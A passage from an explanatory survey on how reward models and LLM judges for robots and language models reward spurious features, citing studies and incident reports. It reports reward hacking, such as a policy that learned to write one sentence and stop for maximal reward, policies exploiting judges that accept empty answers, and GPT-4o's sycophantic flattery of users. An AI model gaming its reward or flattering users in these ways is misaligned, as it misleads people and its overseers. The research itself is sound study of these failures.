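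These models can be useful rewards. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on 45,072 scored episodes and used it to train a real robot arm. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the rewards. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with a person's rewards. In their simulations, reward models with lower error on held-out data tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is more encouraging than the results from Tien and colleagues, but a model with a low average error can still have a large error on one type of behaviour.

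*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a policy on a robot reward model called Robometer made it open the wrong drawer more often. In simulation, where the task was to open the middle drawer, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised the share of attempts that failed by opening the upper drawer by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on task completion.

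Robometer looked accurate because most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a failure where the robot opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It could apparently identify the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

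In a second task, stacking a red cube on a block, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from one of two starting positions, largely regardless of whether it was the red cube or a near-red decoy. When the decoy started in the higher-scoring position, training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. The error disappeared when the two cubes swapped places.

*ARS* (2026) reports that several reward systems gave credit for handling the wrong object in scenes with only two candidate objects. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was told to put an onion in a pot but moved an egg there instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but the comparison models gave the attempt a 4 or 5.

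Elapsed time is another false cue. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a common practice of labelling expert demonstrations with progress that rises in a straight line from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A model could fit these labels perfectly by tracking only elapsed time. They tried to prevent this by giving the model clips that were always eight frames long, playing some segments backwards with falling progress labels, and assigning zero progress to videos paired with another task's instruction.

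Such precautions have not solved the problem in general. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Nearly two thirds of the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task on most of the attempts in which the robot lost ground or never finished. When comparing two frames at a time, GPT-6.1 Sol recognised only 36% of the one-second steps on which the robot lost ground, and Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 33%. Final scores were much more reliable. The attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score was the most complete attempt at the task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

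Some modern evaluators make an error similar to the grasping illusion. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that none of the interfaces let an evaluator report insufficient evidence, so the output format is partly responsible. General-purpose models that received the whole sequence of frames kept their scores nearly constant, which is sensible.

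*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model with only a generic prompt to judge a nut-assembly task. The model often reported success too early, and the policy learned to collect these false rewards without ever completing the task.

### Errors of the labels and errors of the fit

The grasping illusion came from wrong labels. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake, but giving the evaluators better evidence fixed it. The Feeding error arose even though every label was correct, so more accurate evaluators could not have prevented it. A few comparisons with the spoon behind the head might have.

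Discriminators are harder to classify. Their labels correctly record where each frame came from, but the reward should measure how good the behaviour is. A frame in which the policy lifts the block perfectly is still labelled "policy", so the labels become less suitable as the policy improves. Memorising block positions is a separate fitting error. The survival bias is neither a labelling problem nor a fitting error, because it comes from the formula applied to the discriminator's output and remains even when the discriminator is perfect.

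Vision-language rewards combine several of these errors. Labels that assume steady progress over time are wrong whenever a demonstrator pauses or redoes a step, so a reward that tracks elapsed time partly reflects errors in the labels. Confusing two drawers looks more like a fitting error. Robometer's training included mismatched instructions, but Luo and colleagues argue that it needed harder examples, in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

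## Which surface features do language reward models reward?

Length is the best-known surface feature that language reward models reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. They trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs: WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions; Stack, which ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes; and RLCD, which contains dialogues with automatically generated labels. They then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

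| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average response after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward model's held-out accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
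| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from that of other features, the researchers grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges (a token is a word or part of one) and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 during training, but responses of similar length improved by only 0.02. The rest of the gain came from writing longer responses. On Stack, a larger share of the gain appears independent of length, but responses were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

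The last row of the table comes from replacing the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A response of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens gets 0.5. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward.

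Language models acting as simulated annotators judged these contests, and they may also have favoured longer responses. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48%, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model led the policy to add description instead of repetition. The learned reward may have captured more than length, but the policy learned little else from it that the judges valued.

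Length isn't always a spurious feature, because a longer answer often contains more information. A correlation between length and reward also doesn't show whether the model uses length itself or something correlated with it. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), one of two text classifiers trained on the same data relied on cues that the other ignored. Finding out what a model uses requires counterfactual pairs, texts that differ as nearly as possible in only one feature.

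### Newer models and padded answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) built such pairs from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times as long, keeping the final answer the same. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded ones 477.

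They tested five reward models. Four are recent, including the one that led RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. The fifth is a smaller 2023 model built on the DeBERTa network. The table gives the share of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
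| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when their lengths were similar, but it did well when the correct answer was padded, because it scores longer answers higher. Padding the correct answer lowered the newer models' accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points, meaning they more often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected.

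Most readers would also give a lower score to a 477-word solution to a school maths problem. The test requires only that padding not outweigh correctness, which is a fair standard for maths. However, the padding may have introduced other flaws, since the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions and rewrote them.

The reversal also does not hold across RewardBench 2 as a whole, where the newer models still gave longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those figures mix different prompts, and some long responses deserve their scores. Among 64 responses to the same everyday instruction, the newer models' scores had correlations with length between −0.06 and 0.13, compared with the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues had measured. Ordinary variation in length therefore seems to have little effect on the newer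 models' scores, but deliberate padding lowers them, at least in maths.

In open-ended chat, reward models still strongly tend to favour longer answers. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots, in which the person had chosen the shorter answer and it had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models scored the person's choice higher in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. The figure was 23% for one of them, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same Skywork series that penalised padding in maths. Pairs selected this way probably include unusually many careless votes, so even a good reward model is unlikely to score near 100%. But a model that ignored style would not fall far below 50% unless the longer answers really were better.

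Rewards can also favor longer responses without a preference-trained reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where the reward came from a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer. Criteria about whether something was present in the response carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses satisfied more of them.

### Hedging, answer order and familiar style

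Fein and colleagues next compared plain answers with the same answers after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the expression of uncertainty, a good reward model should satisfy

$$r(C) \geq r(C+U) \geq r(I+U) \geq r(I).$$

A direct correct answer is best, and if an answer is wrong, it is better for it to come with a warning.

None of the five models followed this order reliably. When the correct answer contained the hedge and the wrong one didn't, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge 0.7% of the time.

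These models favoured direct answers almost regardless of whether they were right, though the preference is reasonable when they are. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer higher 99.7% of the time on questions where it could identify that answer, and 98.6% of the time on questions where it couldn't. In the one clear exception, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 63% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers. The hedge was one fixed phrase attached to short answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary prose.

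A second test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. Ideally, the high label would raise the score only when the answer was correct. The confidence label a model favoured correlated with correctness at 0.35 for the best model and 0.001 for DeBERTa.

The order of the options in a question also affected scores. In one version of this test, the question listed four possible answers in a sentence, and the researchers moved the correct one from first to last. On maths questions, this changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24.3 points and DeBERTa's by 37.2. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, whereas the newer models generally did better when it came first. The response text was the same in both cases, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

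The size of the order effect depends heavily on the subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap was 1.8 points on MMLU and zero on BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how much the effect matters in ordinary use.

The last feature that Fein and colleagues measured was resemblance to the writing of particular language models. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and text in its own style usually gets a high one. For each of ten language models, the researchers computed the average log-probability per byte of a response, $s_m$, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

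$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median}(s_{\text{others}})$$

Suppose one model gives a response a log-probability of −0.5 per byte, and the median of the other models is −0.7. The difference is +0.2, so the response is more typical of that model than of the rest. Subtracting the median corrects for plain, predictable sentences, which get a high probability from every model.

Across 4,800 responses, the correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and reward had an average size of about 0.1, but it was larger for some language models. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text typical of Llama-2-7B (−0.21), while DeBERTa gave it higher scores (0.16). Squaring the largest correlation suggests that style accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses.

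Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their training data. That may be part of the explanation, but it cannot explain the result for DeBERTa, which is older than Qwen2.5. Text like Qwen2.5's may be better, or more polished in a way that reward models generally favour. The responses differed in content as well as style, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on hedging or order.

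### Which of these features do people favour too?

A reward model that favours lists may be making a mistake, or it may be correctly predicting human judgments. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers people chose on Chatbot Arena with the ones they rejected. The chosen answers were longer, averaging 192 words against 160, and more often contained bold text (7.6% against 4.5%) and lists (38.8% against 31.7%). On a different benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the gap for bold text was much larger, at 42.8% against 16.8%.

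Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour length, bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. However, the human votes also lean slightly towards emojis, which appeared in 0.73% of chosen answers and 0.62% of rejected ones, so people and GPT-4 differ only in how strongly they favour emojis.

A cleaner test compared responses containing each pattern with the same responses after the pattern was removed, using 200 pairs per pattern. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis 87% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model called FsfairX scored the emoji version higher only 15% of the time, but scored the version with bold text higher 95.5% of the time. Another reward model, ArmoRM, was close to neutral on lists (50.5%) and scored bold text higher 98% of the time. A policy trained on one of these models would learn different habits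 from one trained on another.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected human and model judgments on the same counterfactual pairs. To make each pair, a language model rewrote a response to add one feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. Rewriting can also change other things, such as the grammar, so the researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both had passed through the same language model, which should cancel much of the accidental change.

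They did this for 100 questions per feature and took the majority judgment of three people on each pair. The four reward models they tested were all trained on the same public preference dataset.

- Reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, but people chose it only 33.7% of the time.
- For jargon, the figures were 47.5% for reward models and 20.9% for people.
- Reward models scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time, and they went against the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs.
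- Reward models scored the version with more list structure higher 89.5% of the time, which was about the same as the human rate.

People on Chatbot Arena tended to choose longer answers, but the people in this study mostly rejected them. This is probably because longer answers on Chatbot Arena usually contain more substance, while the rewriting in this study added length but little substance. Length was therefore a spurious feature here, but the reward models still tended to reward it.

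The reward models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs, slightly less than half. They erred by treating the two versions as about equal when people clearly preferred the plain one. Training a policy on these rewards would therefore do little to discourage jargon, but would not necessarily encourage it much either.

Vagueness is probably the most worrying of the four, because a broad statement is harder to prove wrong than a specific one. One question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. People chose a response that discussed particular kinds of language model and how to train them. The reward models gave a higher score to one that listed headings such as "Diverse Applications" and explained none of them. Because the questions required expertise, three of the study's researchers judged these pairs themselves, knowing what they were testing for.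 They agreed with each other more than the outside annotators did on any other feature, but independent experts would have been better.

People, however, preferred responses with lists nearly as often as the reward models scored them higher, so any fault comes from the labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a preference can still cause problems, because a policy can add bold text and bullet points far more easily than it can improve its content.

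*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for a wider range of features, covering 12 biases, and reports that even strong models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, remain highly susceptible to several. But all of these tests check for features that somebody already suspected, so they would miss rewards nobody suspected, such as one for extra spaces between words or for invented details.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

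Companies rarely release the reward models behind their chatbots, so most evidence about these models comes from the companies' own accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward for an unexpected feature, the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" in a few responses asked for both words to be included in the investigation.

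The numbers did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common. OpenAI then found that these mentions were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblin mentions per response were roughly 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

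The instructions could explain some of this, but not why goblins had become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others, giving higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

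OpenAI calls this only a "reward signal" and does not say what kind of model produced it. The signal might have come from a reward model trained on preference pairs, or from a general language model grading responses against a written description of the personality. The case therefore shows that a production reward favoured an unintended feature, but not that a model learned to favour it from preference data.

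Creature words went with higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets, but this figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more whimsical in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured whimsy in general, and mentioning goblins may have been the policy's easiest way to produce it. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical outputs would help to separate these explanations.

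The reward's effects spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions as in responses with them.

Fine-tuning data gave the habit a second way to spread. Developers often take a model's outputs and use them as examples for further training, in which a model learns to imitate them. If some highly rewarded outputs mention goblins, the examples will too, and a model trained on them will produce more goblins, which can then enter the next set of examples. OpenAI found many such words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

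OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy option. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention them.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The goblins were mostly harmless, but an earlier episode with GPT-4o was more serious. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

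OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes rate agreeable responses more highly. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

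Research on open reward models makes the explanation plausible. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to each. The models then favoured agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured the more agreeable response slightly less often than people did overall, but their preference differed from the human majority's on about 41% of the pairs. A reward model can therefore favour agreement about as often as people do on average and still differ from them on many individual pairs.

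Unlike the goblins, agreement does earn good ratings from many users, at least in the moment, so a reward model could predict those ratings accurately and still encourage flattery. Before release, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its general evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. That user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with them.

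## Do reward models for reasoning check the reasoning?

Maths problems have right answers, so they test reward models more clearly than chat does. A high score for a wrong solution is a mistake rather than a matter of taste. Developers use three main designs to score reasoning.

An outcome reward model predicts whether a complete solution is correct. To do this properly, it would have to determine whether the final answer is true, which can be about as hard as solving the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that outcome rewards also don't show which step caused a success or failure.

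A process reward model scores each step given the question and the earlier steps, so it would have to check that the step follows from them. Developers then combine the step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into one score $R$, and the right way to do so depends on the model's training. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) uses two rules. The Skywork models estimate the chance of eventual success after each step, so the paper uses the last score, $R = r_n$. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM learned to locate the first error, so the paper uses the lowest score, $R = \min_i r_i$. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the first rule gives 0.7 and the second gives 0.2.

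The third design is a language model judge that receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and outputs yes or no. This should be the easiest job of the three, because the judge only has to find the final answer in the response and decide whether it is equivalent to the reference.

These designs should sometimes give different verdicts on the same solution. In an example from *PRIME* (2026), a model must calculate the area of a circle of radius 2 but uses the formula for the circumference. Both $2\pi r$ and $\pi r^2$ give $4\pi$, so a judge that compares final answers should accept the solution, while a process reward model should mark the step as wrong.

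### Scoring solutions without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of reward models to find out which parts affected the scores. They first gave a Skywork process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters 32 solutions to each question from four maths benchmarks, and measured how far each score moved, up or down, when they changed the input.

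- Removing the question moved the scores least.
- Attaching a different problem's question moved them moderately.
- Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had a larger effect, especially on the school maths problems of GSM8K.
- Cutting the second half of the steps often moved the scores more than cutting the first half.
- Cutting all the steps and leaving only the final answer moved them more than any other cut.

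The researchers then checked whether the changes affected which solution the reward model selected. A policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem for the Skywork models and 8 for the Llama models, and the reward model chose the one with the highest score. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved over four benchmarks.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
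|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, process | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

A solution is only correct relative to a question, so a reward model that checked whether the solution answers the question should do badly when the question is removed. The Skywork models did only 0.4 and 0.2 points worse without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score whether a solution is coherent in itself.

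The Skywork results are weaker evidence than they look, because selection gained only 2 to 3 points. Selection gained more with the Llama models. Removing the question did reduce that gain, by 29% and 23%, but most of it remained with the solution alone.

### Coherence, inference or memory

Alternatively, the reward model may infer the question from the solution, since school maths solutions often restate it. One solution in Tiwari and colleagues' data begins with the fact that Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back, which reveals most of the problem. Other researchers have used this kind of inference as a test. *CogMath* (2025) has models recover a hidden number in a problem from its solution, and *RCOT* (2023) has them reconstruct the whole problem.

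But a reader can only infer the question that the solution answers, which may not be the question that was asked. *RCOT* depends on this difference, because it compares the reconstructed problem with the original to find conditions that the solution leaves out or adds. A reward model without the original can't make this comparison, so for solutions based on a misreading of the question, inferring the question is no better than checking coherence.

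Other errors are visible without the question. A model that checks the steps can reject a solution containing 3 + 3 = 7 without seeing the problem. If most of the wrong solutions contained errors like this, a good checker would also have done nearly as well with the question removed. The experiment doesn't separate these errors from misreadings, which seems to me the most serious gap in the argument for coherence.

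The reward model may also have memorized the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. MATH-500 is one of the benchmarks Xu and colleagues used, and the Skywork reward models are built on Qwen2.5. Memorization would explain why the Skywork models lost less than the Llama models, although the Llama models were also choosing among solutions from a much weaker policy.

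The wrong-question results rule out the simplest version of the coherence reading, in which the models score only the solution. If they did, a solution would get the same score whatever question came with it. But a wrong question made both Llama models select worse solutions than no selection at all. The models evidently use the question when there is one, and seem to check whether everything in the input fits together, so removing the question removes one possible source of contradiction.

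The effect of missing steps is weaker evidence of a flaw in the models, because a teacher who saw only a final answer would also be less sure of the grade.

### Process reward models in 2026

Tiwari and colleagues repeated some of these tests on two process reward models with 7 billion parameters and recorded whether each score rose or fell. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change.

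| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Wording barely affected the scores, unlike with the chat reward models that penalised padded maths answers, but changing the numbers in the question had a large effect. In one example, Jeff's 3 miles become 8 and his 5 trips a week become 7, while the solution still uses the old numbers. The solution is coherent and arrives at 30 miles, but the right answer is now 112. The Qwen model's score drops sharply on such pairs, which shows that it compares the solution with the question.

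Tiwari and colleagues call these models fluency detectors, which seems too strong for the Qwen model. It fits Skywork better, since a false assumption lowered its score by only 0.15. Even there, some of the added assumptions may have been harmless, because the calculation after them stayed the same. (The researchers also swapped whole questions, but their text and their table disagree about which model reacted more.)

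Training a policy on these scores went much worse. The policy, a small language model, attempted problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, and its only reward came from the process reward model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

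The scoring rule makes this almost inevitable. Under $R = \min_i r_i$, another step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. One harmless sentence already earns the maximum score, so attempting the problem only risks lowering it.

The Skywork policy wrote long, elaborate solutions instead. To find out why these scored well, the researchers rephrased the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from phrasing. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can't have come from correct solutions either, because accuracy had hardly improved.

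This policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so even a perfect reward might have taught it little. Low starting accuracy can't explain a case Gupta and Joshi describe, in which training on a process reward model cut a policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. Wrong labels may partly explain such failures. According to the survey, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a public dataset of step labels, are wrong.

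Some newer work addresses these faults. The step verifier in *PRISM* (2026), a prompted language model, gives 0 instead of +1 to a step that is correct but doesn't advance the solution, so an empty opening sentence should earn nothing. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) inserts an error into a correct chain of reasoning and recomputes every later step from it. The later steps are consistent with the error, so a model can't find it by looking for a later contradiction. Models trained on such data were better at selecting solutions to logic problems, and there were preliminary signs of a benefit in maths.

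*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that selecting solutions with the right final answer is a different ability from finding the step where a solution goes wrong. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second ability on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, in which people had marked the first error, if any. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions, so a model that judges 90% of the flawless solutions correctly but only 24% of the flawed ones scores 38.

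| Model | Maths | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best process reward model | 78 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 80 | 59 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, reasoning first | 84 | 64 |

Most of the process reward models had been trained only on maths, and what they learned carried over poorly. The best four missed the first error in 53% of flawed solutions on average. The best four general language models missed it in 27%, but in another 29% they marked an earlier, correct step as wrong. When language models judged the steps of tool-using agents in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), they were lenient instead, leaning towards positive labels.

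### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge can be easy to fool even when it has a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only generic openings to a solution, with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

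The researchers then had a range of judges grade ten contentless responses, some just a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. The table compares how often the judges accepted these responses with how well they agreed with people on ordinary ones. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Agreement with people |
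|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. Ordinary test sets did not reveal this failure because the answers in them are real attempts at the problem.

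For the last row, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to an existing set of 160,000 judgments. Each new example was the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled as wrong, and none matched the responses in the test. The retrained judge accepted almost no empty responses and was no worse at ordinary judging. But the row above shows that most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 judgments, which were not aimed at this fault. The new examples mainly removed the remaining bad cases.

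*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that judges accept empty answers, even when they can see the reference answer, because they tend to solve the question instead of evaluating the response, and that this tendency grows stronger in larger models. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results Zhao and colleagues got when they removed the question from the judge's input. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a set of harder maths problems. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the tendency to solve the question can't fully explain the problem.

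The judges in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better. Gupta and Joshi still find that language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, and they note that Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge has not been tried as a reward in training. In another study they cover, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Retraining the judge prevented the collapses, but a new search found other short inputs that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

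### Judges without a reference

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer GSM8K questions, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and train on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, not empty or padded responses, and a panel of three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55% of them.

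Accuracy was this low because Zhou had the model answer without reasoning at length, which left it plenty of errors to exploit. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects, the acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am \leq 1 - a.$$

At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 points, and it was 74. When the model reasoned before answering, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap was 9 points.

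Telling the judge to recompute the answer did little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing reduced this to 1.2%. The judge could already solve these problems with 93% accuracy, but hadn't used that ability when shown a plausible answer. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis about empty answers, since solving the question only helps if the judge then compares its result with the response. The judge's own answer also has to be correct. On programming problems, writing its own solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

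## Where do the unexpected computations come from?

The failures described so far have four main sources, and a single reward model can have all of them. More than one rule may fit the training data. People's labels may favour something the designer does not want. The base model may lean towards some answers before preference training begins. And in the responses that people compare, good quality may occur together with an irrelevant feature.

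### Two features that always occur together

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. These labels are correct, but they fit a preference for red just as well as a preference for size.

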